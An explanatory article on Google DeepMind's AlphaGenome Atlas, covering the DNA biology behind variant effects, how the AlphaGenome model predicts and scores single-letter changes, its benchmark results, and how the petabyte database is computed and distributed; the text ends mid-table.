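# AlphaGenome Atlas: Google DeepMind's predicted effects for every single-letter change in human DNA

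## What the Atlas contains and the genetics behind it

AlphaGenome Atlas is a database of the predicted effects of every possible change that replaces one DNA letter with another in the human genome, about 9 billion changes in all. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, released it on 8 September 2026. The company's AI model, AlphaGenome, predicted the effects of each change inside cells. The database is one petabyte, or a million gigabytes, according to the announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026). Academic researchers can search it for free through a website. A paper of the same name by Jun Cheng, Kyle Taylor, Lauren Nicolaisen and colleagues (2026) describes how they built and tested the database. Google DeepMind worked with partners at eight universities, hospitals and research institutes, including the Broad Institute and the University of Exeter.

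The Atlas provides four resources for studying variants, which are differences from the standard DNA sequence. Most of the petabyte of data is molecular predictions, which estimate how each variant alters gene activity and related processes across hundreds of human and mouse cell types and tissues. The average variant has about 27,000 of these predictions, according to *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions for the effect of all 9 billion* (Kahn, 2026). The AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score combines the evidence on a variant into one number for ranking, with 10 marking the top 10% and 30 the top 0.1%. Feature attributions divide each AVI score among its inputs, so a user can see whether, for example, a predicted change in gene expression accounts for most of a high score. The fourth resource is a catalogue of more than 2,500 motifs, short DNA sequences that recur throughout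 the genome, with their locations.

The Atlas as released in September holds predictions from the first AlphaGenome model. *AlphaGenome 2* (Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newer model on 11 November.

### From DNA letters to proteins

DNA consists of two chains, each built from four chemical units called bases: adenine (A), cytosine (C), guanine (G) and thymine (T). A always pairs with T on the opposite chain, and G with C, so the sequence of one chain determines the other. Scientific American's *New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases* compares the molecule to a twisting ladder, with a base pair for each rung. If one letter in a pair changes, the other changes to match when the cell next copies its DNA, so the two changes count as a single-letter change.

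A genome is an organism's full set of DNA, and the human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Some stretches of it are genes, and most of the familiar genes carry instructions for making a protein. Proteins are chains of amino acids that carry out most of a cell's functions. To make a protein, the cell first copies the gene into a related molecule, RNA, in a step called transcription. It then translates the RNA into protein three letters at a time. Each group of three letters, called a codon, stands for one of 20 amino acids or for "stop". The table that matches the 64 possible codons to amino acids is called the genetic code. Biologists worked it out in the 1960s, and it is nearly the same in every living thing.

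Only about 2% of the genome codes for protein in this way. Kohli and Avsec (2026), in *AlphaGenome Atlas*, write that scientists understand this coding part relatively well but have only limited knowledge of the other 98%, the non-coding part. Some non-coding DNA lies inside genes, and a typical human gene contains long stretches of it. An earlier Scientific American article on AlphaGenome notes that under a broader definition of a gene, genes make up roughly 40% of the genome. Biologists still disagree about how much non-coding DNA has a function, but Google DeepMind points out that it contains most of the variants that studies have tied to human traits.

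### How non-coding DNA controls a gene

A liver cell and a neuron in the same person carry the same genome, but they use different genes, and at different rates. Non-coding DNA controls much of this. A gene's promoter, where the transcription machinery assembles, lies next to the start of the gene. Other control regions, called enhancers, can lie hundreds of thousands of letters away and raise a gene's activity in particular tissues or at particular stages of life.

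Promoters and enhancers work through transcription factors, proteins that bind to short DNA sequences and help or hinder transcription of a gene. Changing one letter in such a sequence may weaken or prevent binding, while a change elsewhere may create a new binding site.

DNA in the cell nucleus winds around proteins, forming a combination called chromatin. Most transcription factors can reach the DNA where chromatin is loosely packed ("open") but not where it is tightly packed ("closed"). The pattern of open and closed chromatin differs between cell types, so the same enhancer may be active in blood and silent in the liver.

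Splicing is a further layer of control that acts on the RNA copy. The cell cuts out some sections, called introns, and joins the remaining ones, called exons. Short DNA sequences mark the splice sites where the cuts fall, and nearly all human introns begin with GT and end with AG. Cells often skip sections of a gene, as The New York Times (2026) explains, so one gene can yield several versions of a protein, some of them in only one tissue. A variant can disrupt a splice site, and the cell may then drop an exon. A variant deep inside an intron can also create a false splice site, which leaves extra letters in the RNA and sometimes extra amino acids in the protein.

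Changes of this kind can cause serious disease without altering any codons. In *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, Avsec and colleagues (2026) revisit a well-studied case, the gene *TAL1* in an aggressive T-cell leukaemia. Earlier research had found groups of mutations on either side of the gene that create new enhancers, and a single-letter change inside an intron. All of them increase the activity of *TAL1*, which drives cancer when too active.

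### Nine billion possible changes

Geneticists identify changes in DNA by comparing it with a reference genome, an agreed standard sequence in which every position has a number. The Atlas uses the current standard for most work, called hg38 or GRCh38. Its makers combined DNA from several donors, and at some positions it has the less common letter, so it doesn't represent an ideal genome.

The reference genome gives each variant an exact position. *GIA* (Lim, 2026), a study of DNA and ageing, examines a variant at position 105,380,928 of chromosome 2, where the reference has an A and some people have a G. The A is the reference allele and the G is the alternate allele. This kind of one-letter change at one position is called a single-nucleotide variant, or SNV.

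Each position in the reference genome has three possible SNVs; an A, for example, can change to C, G or T. The genome has about 3 billion positions, so there are about 9 billion possible SNVs. Since 2% of the genome is coding, some 180 million of them fall in coding DNA and the rest in non-coding DNA.

A complete list is useful because almost any SNV compatible with life probably exists in somebody and may one day turn up in a patient's test results. Any one person differs from the reference at only four or five million positions, but each child is born with roughly 60 to 70 single-letter changes that neither parent carried. Across eight billion living people, that comes to about 500 billion such changes, an average of more than 50 for every SNV on the list.

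The Atlas team scored more than 100 million insertions and deletions (indels) already recorded in population databases. They could not score every possible indel, because an insertion can have any length and any sequence. The SNV predictions assess one change at a time against the reference genome, so they leave out the combinations of variants that real people carry.

### Rare variants and harmful ones

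Two kinds of evidence about harm existed long before the Atlas, and both figure in how its makers built and tested the AVI score.

People carry two copies of most chromosomes, and a variant's allele frequency is the share of those copies, across a population, that have it. A group of 50,000 people has 100,000 copies of chromosome 2, so a variant on 100 of them has an allele frequency of 0.1%. Harmful variants tend to stay rare. If a variant causes a grave illness in childhood, the people who have it will on average have fewer children, so fewer copies pass to the next generation and the variant remains rare or dies out. Biologists call this negative selection. According to Switzerland Omics (2026), a genomics site that reviewed the Atlas paper in detail, the AVI model learned from this pattern, with rarity standing in for harm.

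Rarity is only a rough sign that a variant is harmful. Most rare variants are harmless and are rare only because they arose recently. Some harmful variants also persist because selection removes them slowly. Tay-Sachs disease, for example, affects only children who inherit a faulty copy of the gene from both parents, while people with one faulty copy stay healthy and can pass it on. Selection also has little effect on variants that cause illness after the usual age of having children. Occasionally, a harmful variant becomes common because it also has a benefit. The variant that causes sickle cell anaemia has an allele frequency above 10% in parts of Africa, where a single copy protects against severe malaria.

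The other evidence is clinical judgement. When a laboratory finds a suspicious variant in a patient, specialists weigh how rare it is, whether sick relatives share it and healthy ones lack it, what experiments have shown, and what computer tools predict. Under standards that two American professional bodies published in 2015, they place it in one of five classes: benign, likely benign, uncertain significance, likely pathogenic or pathogenic. "Pathogenic" therefore records specialists' conclusion that the variant causes disease, which they can revise. ClinVar, a public archive run by the US National Institutes of Health, collects these classifications from laboratories and expert panels around the world.

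Researchers who build a variant score usually test it by checking whether it scores pathogenic variants in ClinVar higher than benign ones. ClinVar is the most convenient benchmark available, but Switzerland Omics warns that the test can be circular. Specialists classify variants partly by their frequency, their conservation across species and existing predictions, and new scores use much of the same information. A score can therefore agree with ClinVar partly because both rely on the same evidence. Excluding the variants a model was trained on does not fully solve this problem.

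### Reading a coding change and a non-coding one

The sickle cell variant shows what geneticists can learn from the genetic code. It changes an A to a T in the gene for beta-globin, part of the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. This turns the codon GAG, which stands for glutamic acid, into GTG, which stands for valine. Geneticists can therefore use the code to identify which amino acid was replaced, what replaced it, and where in the protein. It is often harder to determine whether the swap does damage, which Google DeepMind built an earlier model, AlphaMissense, to estimate, but geneticists at least start out knowing how the protein has changed.

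Lim's variant on chromosome 2 changes an A to a G in an intron of the gene *FHL2*, inside a stretch that a public database lists as an enhancer. It changes no codon, and no table lists its consequences. The letter may be part of a binding site for a transcription factor, in which case the effect depends on whether a given cell type contains that factor and has open chromatin at the spot. The enhancer may act on *FHL2* or on some other gene. The change could also disturb splicing or have no effect.

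Lim ran the variant through AlphaGenome, looking only at blood cells. The model predicted more open chromatin, most strongly in a type of immature blood cell, and more *FHL2* RNA. Of the 15 variants that Lim ranked this way, it had the largest predicted effect on chromatin and factor binding, with a score of 1.64 compared with 0.73 for the next highest. These are still only predictions, but they are specific enough to test in a laboratory, which the variant's position alone would not have been. Lim cautions that overlap with an enhancer does not prove anything about function, and that the variant may simply be inherited along with a nearby one that causes the effect.

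For years, many researchers dealt with this difficulty by leaving non-coding DNA out. *Genome-wide compendium and functional assessment of in vivo heart enhancers* (2016) attributes this omission, even in studies that had sequenced whole genomes, to a lack of annotations and analytical tools. The paper lists more than 80,000 enhancers predicted to be active in the human heart alone, which gives an idea of how much such studies left out.

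### Why laboratories cannot test them all

Experiments can show what a variant does, but for most of the history of genetics researchers tested variants one at a time, often long after they were first found in patients. *An Atlas of Variant Effects to understand the genome at nucleotide resolution* (2023) describes newer, much faster methods called multiplexed assays, which measure huge numbers of variants at once and can cover every possible single-letter change in one gene or regulatory element. An international alliance of hundreds of researchers hopes to make such maps for every protein-coding gene and regulatory element in the genome.

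A laboratory that measured a million variants a day would need about 25 years to measure all 9 billion, and it would then have only one kind of measurement in one type of cell. It could miss the effect of a variant that acts only in neurons or only on splicing. The laboratory would have to start again for each additional cell type or process, and some human cells, such as those of the living brain, are hard to obtain in any quantity. Google DeepMind instead predicted the effects with a model trained on existing laboratory measurements.

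## How AlphaGenome predicts the effect of a DNA change

AlphaGenome takes a stretch of DNA about a million letters long and predicts what thousands of laboratory experiments would measure along it. To estimate a variant's effect, a researcher runs the model twice, once with the reference allele and once with the alternate allele, and compares the two sets of predictions.

Each predicted readout is a track, a series of values along the DNA for one kind of experiment in one cell type or tissue. One track might show how much RNA liver tissue makes from each letter, and another might show how open the chromatin is in a blood cell line. Programs that predict tracks from DNA letters are called sequence-to-function models, and they had existed for about ten years before AlphaGenome.

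### Length against detail

Most earlier models had to give up either input length or detail, as the AlphaGenome team explains in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (*Nature*, January 2026). SpliceAI, a 2019 model that finds splice sites, makes a prediction for every letter but takes in at most 10,000 letters, so a distant enhancer can't affect its output. Enformer (2021) and Borzoi (2025) take in roughly 200,000 and 500,000 letters, but Enformer gives only one value for every 128 letters and Borzoi one for every 32. Values this coarse blur transcription factor binding sites, which are often only about ten letters long, and splice sites, which must be located to the exact letter.

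AlphaGenome takes in 1,048,576 letters of DNA and still makes most kinds of prediction for each individual letter. The team chose this length to cover most of the DNA that controls a gene. In 465 of 471 experimentally confirmed enhancer-gene pairs, the enhancer lies within a million letters of the gene.

### The path of one sequence through the model

When AlphaGenome's window is centred on the *FHL2* variant that Lim studied, it runs from about position 104.86 million to 105.91 million on chromosome 2 and covers the whole gene and its neighbours.

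The first part of the model, the encoder, uses convolution. A convolution slides a small filter along the sequence and calculates how well the letters at each position match the filter's pattern. The first layer has 768 filters, each 15 letters wide. The model learns the patterns during training; nobody enters known binding sites by hand. After each round of filtering, the encoder halves the length of the sequence by keeping the larger value from each pair of neighbours. Seven halvings reduce 1,048,576 positions to 8,192. Each remaining position represents 128 letters, described by a list of 1,536 numbers.

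So far the model has used only local information. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues report in *AlphaGenome*, the June 2025 preprint which describes the full design, that the encoder reaches 513 letters to either side of each 128-letter block. That is enough to recognise a binding site, but not to connect an enhancer to a gene 50,000 letters away.

A transformer, the type of network also used in language models, makes these longer connections. In each of its nine layers, it calculates how much weight each position should give to every other position, then updates each position with information from the others according to those weights. The model shortens the sequence first because 8,192 positions form about 67 million pairs, while one position per letter would form about a trillion.

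Alongside the transformer, the model maintains a 512-by-512 grid in which each cell describes a pair of 2,048-letter stretches of DNA. It uses the grid mainly to predict which parts of the DNA touch when the chromosome folds in the nucleus. The grid also feeds back into the transformer's weights.

The decoder then doubles the number of positions seven times, until there is again one for each letter. Doubling alone would not restore the detail lost in the encoder. For example, the compressed description of a 128-letter block might indicate that the block contains a splice site, but not which letter it falls on. Skip connections supply the missing detail by copying the encoder's results at each length to the decoder step of the same length. Each letter's final description therefore combines its exact surroundings with information from far away.

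For most tracks, the last step is a weighted sum of the numbers at each position, with separate weights for each track. A splice junction joins two positions, so the model instead compares each site where an intron could begin with each site where one could end.

The model has about 450 million parameters, the numbers set during training, which is small compared with current language models. It predicts 5,930 tracks in 11 modalities for human DNA and 1,128 tracks for mouse DNA.

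| Modality | What it measures | Human tracks | Letters per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA-seq | Amount of RNA from each position | 667 | 1 |
| CAGE | Where transcription starts | 546 | 1 |
| PRO-cap | Where transcription starts, from newly made RNA | 12 | 1 |
| DNase-seq | Open chromatin, from the cuts an enzyme makes | 305 | 1 |
| ATAC-seq | Open chromatin, from the insertions another enzyme makes | 167 | 1 |
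| Transcription factor ChIP-seq | Where a particular transcription factor binds | 1,617 | 128 |
| Histone ChIP-seq | Chemical marks on the proteins that DNA winds around | 1,116 | 128 |
| Splice sites | Whether an intron can begin or end here | 4 | 1 |
| Splice site usage | How often cells use the site | 734 | 1 |
| Splice junctions | Which two sites cells join, and how often | 734 | 1 |
| Contact maps | Which stretches of DNA touch | 28 | 2,048 |

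Nearly half of the tracks concern transcription factors and histone marks, and for these AlphaGenome is no finer than Enformer was.

### What the model learned from

The measurements came from four public collections. ENCODE, an international project to catalogue the working parts of the genome, supplied most types of data. GTEx added RNA measurements from dozens of tissues taken from deceased donors. FANTOM5 supplied the CAGE data, and the 4D Nucleome project supplied the contact maps.

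Avsec and colleagues mostly kept experiments on untreated cells without genetic modification, and they dropped those with serious quality warnings. Where several experiments covered the same tissue or cell type, they averaged the results. For GTEx, they averaged over all the donors of each tissue, which removes the differences between people. The training data therefore include no comparisons between people who carry a variant and people who don't. In *AlphaGenome*, a 2026 conference talk, Kosiorek, one of the model's developers, describes the model as having trained on just two examples, the human and mouse reference genomes.

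The training data do let a model compare different places in the same genome. A transcription factor's binding sequence appears at thousands of places, sometimes exactly and sometimes with a letter or two changed, and the measurements show which of these the factor binds. From enough of these comparisons, a model can learn how much each letter contributes to binding. It can then use this to predict the effect of a change at a place where the training data contained only one version of the sequence. But a model can predict tracks well and still get the effects of variants wrong, so the team tested the two separately.

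### Sixty-four teachers and one student

Training had two stages. The first, pretraining, repeatedly took a million-letter window from one of the two genomes, compared the model's predictions with the measurements, and adjusted the parameters to reduce the error. For most tracks, the error had two parts, one for the total signal in each eighth of the window and one for how the signal was spread out within that eighth.

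Only about 3,000 windows of this size fit end to end in the human genome, which is not many for a model with 450 million parameters. To add variety, the training program shifted each window at random by up to 1,024 letters and, half the time, used the opposite strand of the DNA.

The team first trained four versions of the model, each on three-quarters of the genome, so that every version could be tested on DNA left out of its training. The team then trained 64 more versions on the whole genome. Each training run took about four hours on 512 processor cores.

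In the second stage, called distillation, a new model of the same design (the student) learned to reproduce the predictions of these 64 models (the teachers). The teachers make somewhat different errors, so averaging their predictions partly cancels the errors out, but running 64 models for each variant would be slow. Because the student learned from all the teachers in turn, its predictions come close to their average.

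Distillation also let the team train on DNA that no laboratory had measured, because the teachers can make predictions for any sequence. Avsec and colleagues replaced 4% of the letters in each window with randomly chosen ones, added an average of one short insertion, deletion or inversion, and trained the student to match the teachers' output on the altered sequence. Without these changes, the student scored 0.06 lower at predicting whether a variant raises or lowers a gene's activity, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

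Researchers use the student model to score variants. It takes less than a second per variant on an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. At one second each, scoring the 9 billion SNVs in the Atlas on a single H100 would take about 285 years.

### From two predictions to one score

Running the model on both alleles produces billions of numbers, most of them nearly identical between the two. A variant effect score reduces these to one number per track. That number is the difference between the two alleles' predictions, each summed or averaged over the part of the window that matters for the assay. Avsec and colleagues recommend 19 such scores, which they chose by testing alternatives on benchmark variants.

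For open chromatin, the relevant part is a stretch of 501 letters with the variant in the middle. The formula is:

accessibility score = log₂ [ (sum of ALT + 1) / (sum of REF + 1) ]

REF and ALT are the values predicted for the reference and alternate alleles. The added 1 comes from Google DeepMind's *How variant scoring works*, a guide to the newer AlphaGenome 2. The preprint gives the same formula for the first model but uses a letter in place of the 1.

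In an invented example with a window of only five letters, the model predicts values of 10, 20, 25, 15 and 9 with the reference allele, which add up to 79, and 3, 5, 6, 4 and 1 with the alternate allele, which add up to 19. Adding 1 to each sum gives a score of log₂(20/80), or −2. Each unit is a doubling or a halving, so −2 means that the signal falls to about a quarter. The added 1 prevents extreme scores where there is hardly any signal. If the reference sum were 0 and the alternate sum were 0.2, the plain ratio would be infinite, but the formula gives a score of about 0.26.

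For gene expression, the relevant part is the gene's exons, wherever they lie in the window:

expression score = log (mean of ALT + 0.001) − log (mean of REF + 0.001)

The expression score uses the natural logarithm instead. If the invented variant also lowered the average RNA signal across a gene's exons from 0.5 to 0.3, its expression score would be −0.51. The model calculates a separate score for each gene that fits completely inside the window, so one track can produce several scores. This helps explain why an average variant in the Atlas has about 27,000 predictions when there are only 5,930 tracks.

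Other modalities use variations on these two formulas. The score for transcription factor binding covers the same 501-letter stretch as the one for open chromatin, while the score for histone marks, which spread more widely, covers 2,001 letters. For insertions and deletions, the program first lines up the two sequences, representing the inserted letters by their highest value and counting deleted letters as zero. Some of the 19 scores record the higher of the two signals rather than the difference between them, which shows whether the variant lies in an active region.

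One example in the *Nature* paper is a change from A to C on chromosome 22 that is associated with lower activity of the gene *APOL4* in GTEx donors. AlphaGenome also predicts lower activity. Its expression score for the change is −1.52 in part of the colon, which means a fall to about a fifth of the reference level.

The team used in silico mutagenesis to find out why the model predicts a fall. They changed each nearby letter, one at a time, to each of the three alternatives and recorded how the prediction changed. The letters that most affected the prediction looked like the start of an intron, and the variant disrupts that pattern. This probably causes cells to splice the RNA incorrectly and end up with less of it. The Atlas applies the same procedure to the entire genome.

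### Scoring changes in splicing

AlphaGenome has one score for accessibility around the variant but three for splicing, because splicing can change in several ways. The first is the largest change, anywhere in the gene, in the predicted probability that a letter is a splice site. The second is the largest change in splice site usage, the share of RNA copies in which the cell uses the site instead of skipping it. The third is the largest change, on a logarithmic scale, in how often two particular sites are joined.

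The first two scores range from 0 to 1, while the junction score typically goes up to about 5. Avsec and colleagues divide the junction score by 5 and add it to the other two. For example, invented scores of 0.6 for the splice site, 0.5 for usage and 2 for the junction give a total of 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4, or 1.5. None of the three scores includes the direction of the change, so a high total means that splicing probably changes, but a researcher has to look at the predicted tracks to see how.

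The *Nature* paper applies AlphaGenome to a four-letter deletion in the gene *DLG1*. In one GTEx donor who carries the deletion, cells in an artery of the lower leg skip an exon. The model predicts less use of the exon's splice site, loss of the junctions at the exon's edges, a new junction that bypasses the exon, and much less RNA from it.

### Several kinds of evidence from the same two runs

The scores for every modality come from the same pair of runs, so a researcher can check whether they are consistent with each other. The team tried this on the leukaemia mutations near *TAL1*, one of which inserts a few letters about 7,500 letters from the gene. In the type of blood-forming cell closest to the cancer's origin, AlphaGenome predicted more of the histone marks typical of active enhancers at the insertion, fewer repressive marks near the start of *TAL1*, and more *TAL1* RNA.

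In silico mutagenesis then pointed to the cause, a binding site for a transcription factor called MYB, which laboratory work had also found in 2014. In the reference sequence, no change within 40 letters of the insertion point had a predicted effect on *TAL1*. With the insertion in place, changes to the letters that form the MYB site did. The analysis also identified a second possible binding site nearby, whose role is still unknown.

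This test shows that the model can reproduce a mechanism the team already knew. That is still stronger evidence than a single matching score. The mutations in patients also had larger predicted effects on *TAL1* than random insertions of the same length at the same places.

### The quantile score

Raw scores from different tracks are hard to compare because accessibility and splice site scores, for example, are on different scales, and even within one modality some tracks vary much more than others. AlphaGenome therefore also reports a quantile score, which ranks a variant's raw score against those of common variants on the same track.

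The comparison group is 348,126 single-letter variants on chromosome 22, each with an allele frequency above 1% in at least one ancestry group of gnomAD, a public database of human variation. Avsec and colleagues chose common variants because they should be less likely to have large effects than variants picked at random from the genome.

For scores without a direction, such as those for splicing, the quantile score is the share of common variants that score lower. For scores with a direction, it is twice that share minus 1, so it runs from −1 to 1, with 0 in the middle of the ranking. For example, if 0.5% of common variants score lower than the invented accessibility score of −2, its quantile score is 2 × 0.005 − 1 = −0.99. The *APOL4* variant has a quantile score of −1.00 after rounding.

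A quantile score near 1 or −1 means that an effect is unusual for that track, but not necessarily large. If common variants hardly change a track, a slight effect is enough for an extreme quantile score. At either end, variants that score beyond the most extreme common ones get practically the same quantile, so only the raw score can distinguish a strong effect from an even stronger one. According to Google DeepMind's *FAQs*, AlphaGenome 2 reports only raw scores.

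### Results against other models

In *Nature*, the team compared AlphaGenome with the strongest outside model available for each of 50 tasks. The team chose the tasks, but several came from datasets that developers of rival models had assembled. The team developed the scoring methods on variants from one group of chromosomes and used variants from the others for the final results.

AlphaGenome did better than the outside model on 22 of the 24 tasks that involved predicting tracks in DNA it hadn't trained on. It improved on Borzoi by 14.7% in predicting how a gene's activity differs between cell types. Its lead over specialised models varied widely. It improved on Orca by 42.3% in predicting differences in DNA contacts between two cell types, but it improved on ChromBPNet, a specialist in open chromatin, by 1.6% in predicting ATAC-seq signal.

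The other 26 tasks were about variant effects, and AlphaGenome equalled or beat the outside model in 25. The clearest gains were in gene expression. GTEx has identified many variants associated with higher or lower activity of a gene, and statistical methods can narrow these down to the ones most likely to be responsible. AlphaGenome scored 0.80 at predicting whether such a variant raises or lowers activity, and Borzoi scored 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. The gap is wider if a researcher accepts only predictions strong enough to have the direction right 90% of the time, though AlphaGenome then covers only 41% of these variants, compared with 19% for Borzoi.

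AlphaGenome did less well at telling a responsible variant from others at a similar distance from the gene. Its expression scores were only about as good as Borzoi's on this task. The team trained a second, simpler model to combine AlphaGenome's scores from several modalities, which raised the result from 0.68 to 0.75, compared with 0.71 for Borzoi. So the other modalities contained useful information that was not in the expression scores.

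AlphaGenome performed best in six of seven splicing tests, often by a small margin. In one, it separated pathogenic from benign ClinVar variants that lie outside the immediate splice sites and don't alter a protein's amino acids. Its AUPRC was 0.66, compared with 0.64 for Pangolin, a specialised splicing model. AUPRC measures ranking quality and suits cases where true positives are few; higher is better. Pangolin did better, by 0.54 to 0.51, on the one variant task AlphaGenome didn't win. That task used laboratory measurements of how rare variants affect splicing in artificial gene fragments, not ClinVar classifications or population data.

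The team also retrained AlphaGenome with parts of the design changed, to see what the improvements depended on. Training on single-letter measurements helped most in predicting splicing and open chromatin tracks. It made little difference to the variant tasks, probably because most of those scores add up the signal over a window or a gene. Training on longer sequences had a clearer benefit. Models trained on a million letters at a time did better than those trained on 32,000 or fewer, even when the team tested both on the full million letters.

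## How nine billion predictions were computed, stored and released

Researchers could use AlphaGenome for more than a year before the Atlas came out, but mainly for small jobs. Most used it through an API, which let their own programs send requests to Google's computers. According to Google DeepMind's *Exploring the genome with AlphaGenome*, the home page of the API's documentation, the API suits studies that need thousands of predictions but probably not those that need more than a million. A single patient has four or five million variants. For the Atlas, Google DeepMind ran the model on every possible SNV in advance, so researchers can now look up a score instead of computing it.

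### Running the model on the whole genome

The team applied in silico mutagenesis to every position in hg38. Scoring the three SNVs at one position separately would take six model runs, two for each. But the reference sequence is the same every time, so a program can predict its tracks once and reuse them. Neighbouring positions can also share a reference prediction, as long as the million-letter window stays in the same place. Zitnik Lab's *Alphagenome Tools*, a guide to a Harvard Medical School group's software for querying the model, estimates that scanning a short region takes about three runs per letter, so the reference adds almost none. At that rate, 3 billion letters take about 9 billion runs.

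Distillation greatly reduces the computing time needed to score every SNV. At one second per run, 1,000 H100 chips would take a little over three months using the student model and about 18 years running each of the 64 teachers.

Google DeepMind computed the predictions once, so each query is only a database lookup. But the scores apply only to one version of the model and one reference genome, and a researcher who wants to change either has to run the model again.

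### Insertions and deletions

There are about 1.4 million possible insertions of up to ten letters at each position, or some 4 quadrillion across the genome. The team instead scored at least 100 million indels from three collections: gnomAD; the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on about half a million British volunteers; and All of Us, a similar programme run by the US National Institutes of Health.

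An indel changes the length of the sequence, so AlphaGenome's software has to line up the two predictions before comparing them. Suppose three letters have predicted values of 4, 9 and 6 with the reference allele. The alternate allele lacks the middle letter, and the other two have values of 5 and 6. The software puts a zero in the gap, so it compares 4, 9, 6 with 5, 0, 6.

Insertions and deletions (indels) also cause a second problem, inside the model, that lining up the output doesn't solve. A one-letter insertion shifts every later letter's position within the encoder's 128-letter blocks, which can slightly change the predictions for reasons unrelated to biology. Google DeepMind scored the Atlas indels with a "shift-augmentation strategy". In models of this kind, that usually means repeating the prediction with the window moved by a few letters and averaging the results, which limits the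 influence of any single division into blocks.

An indel's position can also be recorded in more than one way. In the sequence CAAAT, deleting any of the three A's leaves CAAT, so three positions describe the same change. Geneticists normally record the leftmost one. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGenome's software doesn't shift indels to that position automatically but includes a function that does. A researcher who skips this step could fail to match an indel with the same indel in another database.

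The indel scores are also less accessible than the SNV scores. The three files that Google DeepMind offers for bulk download cover only SNVs, as does Zitnik Lab's software for looking up Atlas scores. The software's guide directs users to run the model live for any indel.

### What the Atlas stores for each variant

Each SNV has an average of 27,000 numbers, or roughly 15,000 without the scores that Switzerland Omics calls "active-allele" scores. These record the stronger of the two alleles' signals instead of the difference between them.

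Two hypothetical variants show why both kinds of score are useful. The first lowers the predicted signal for open chromatin from 79 to 19, and the second lowers it from 7 to 1. The accessibility formula adds 1 to each sum and takes the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, so both variants score −2 (from 20/80 and 2/8). Their active-allele scores, 79 and 7, show that the first variant weakens a strong signal, while the second changes DNA that was hardly open to begin with.

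Zitnik Lab lists the scores by name. Twelve measure a difference:

- two for open chromatin
- two for the start of transcription
- one each for transcription factor binding, histone marks and the amount of RNA
- three for splicing
- one for polyadenylation, the step that gives an RNA copy its tail of A's
- one for contacts between stretches of DNA

The first seven also have an active-allele version, which brings the total to the 19 scores that AlphaGenome's developers recommend.

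The program calculates RNA scores separately for each gene, and they make up a large part of the 27,000 numbers. Active-allele scores account for about 12,000 of the total. Six of them, all except RNA, cover 3,763 human tracks, so the remaining 8,000 or so numbers must come mostly from RNA. With 667 human RNA tracks, that corresponds to roughly a dozen genes in an average million-letter window. This estimate leaves out the mouse tracks, but it shows why the count varies between variants. An SNV with no gene in its window would have fewer than 8,000 numbers, while one in a region with many genes could have far more than 27,000.

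The average is also consistent with the size of the database. Nine billion variants with 27,000 numbers each make about 243 trillion numbers. Computers commonly use four bytes per number, which would bring the total to 972 terabytes, close to the petabyte that Google DeepMind reports. The indels would add about 1% to the total. The real files may use compression or a different number format, so this calculation only checks that the published figures fit together.

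The Atlas stores these scores but not the full tracks used to compute them. For one allele, AlphaGenome predicts 2,435 human tracks at each of a million letters, or about 2.5 billion numbers. Storing them all for every SNV would take about 90,000 petabytes. A researcher who wants to see the shape of a predicted change, such as which exon loses its RNA, still has to run the model on that variant.

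Google DeepMind compares the Atlas with the database for AlphaFold, its model that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In 2022 the company expanded that database to more than 200 million predicted structures. Laboratories had determined about 190,000 by then. Google DeepMind says the Atlas is more than 30 times larger than the AlphaFold Database, which implies that the older database is no more than about 33 terabytes. The average entry is similar in size in both, at about 110 kilobytes for a variant and at most 165 for a protein, so the Atlas is larger because it has about 45 times as many entries.

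### The website and the API

The simplest way to use the Atlas is through its website, which requires no programming. Google DeepMind took the idea from the AlphaFold Database, where biologists could look up a protein without writing code. At the launch, Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the company's science research, told reporters that anyone could now access a comprehensive map of human variation "by simply opening a browser", as Kahn reports.

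The API suits researchers who have a list of variants or want to use the scores in their own programs. Each lookup needs the chromosome, position, reference allele and alternate allele. For the variant that Lim studied, these are chromosome 2, position 105,380,928, A and G. Positions must refer to hg38, so researchers with older data must convert their positions first. The software counts positions from 1 for a single variant but from 0 for a region, so a region that contains only Lim's variant starts at 105,380,927. A user who overlooks this difference will be off by one letter.

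Zitnik Lab's software can also retrieve the scores of every SNV in a region of up to 10,000 letters, enough to rank all 30,000 possible changes in and around a promoter. Before the Atlas, a researcher had to run the model for each change. The software limits live scans, which run the model instead of retrieving stored scores, to 500 letters because a scan of that length takes about 1,500 runs.

By default, a lookup returns only the AVI score. A user who asks for molecular predictions gets the 20 tracks with the largest effects for each kind of score, out of the hundreds of tracks available. A large raw score can partly reflect how much a track varies in general. Someone studying the liver may therefore find no liver track among the 20 even if the variant has a clear effect there, so requesting more tracks is safer.

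The Atlas is also available as a "skill" for Google Antigravity, a programming tool in which AI agents carry out tasks. A skill is a package of instructions that an agent can load when needed. A researcher can describe a problem in ordinary language, and the agent chooses the queries, retrieves the scores and sorts them. The agent uses the same predictions as the website and the API, so its results are not additional evidence.

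### What fits in the downloads

Researchers studying thousands of genomes need the scores on their own computers, because fetching scores for the whole genome in regions of 10,000 letters would take about 300,000 requests. Google DeepMind offers three files for such work, and Switzerland Omics describes their contents.

The main file is 88.5 gigabytes and contains the AVI score of every SNV, both as the model's raw output and as a rank on the PHRED scale. Laboratories usually store a person's variants in a standard text format called VCF, with one line per variant. A program can add the matching AVI score to each line, and a researcher can then sort several million variants by predicted impact.

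The second file, at 20.6 gigabytes, contains only the sum of the three splicing scores, called the merged splicing score. Google DeepMind's *Scoring variants on their splicing effect* gives the code for this calculation. The program takes the highest value of each score across all genes and tissues, then adds the three values. The merged score might therefore combine a variant's largest effect on splice site usage, found in the brain, with its largest effect on junctions, found in muscle. A high score is a good reason to look more closely at splicing, but a researcher can't tell from it which tissue is affected, and can't always tell which gene.

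The third and largest file, at 283.9 gigabytes, contains the feature attributions for all 18 inputs to the AVI score. It also lacks tissue-level detail, because the AVI model receives one summary number for each kind of regulatory effect. The attributions can therefore show that gene expression was the main reason for a score, but not gene expression in a particular tissue, such as the heart.

The files total 393 gigabytes, about 0.04% of the full database. At one gigabit per second, they would take under an hour to download, while the full database, which is about a petabyte, would take about three months.

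| Question | Where a researcher can find the answer |
|---|---|
| Which of a patient's SNVs have the highest predicted impact? | AVI file (88.5 GB) |
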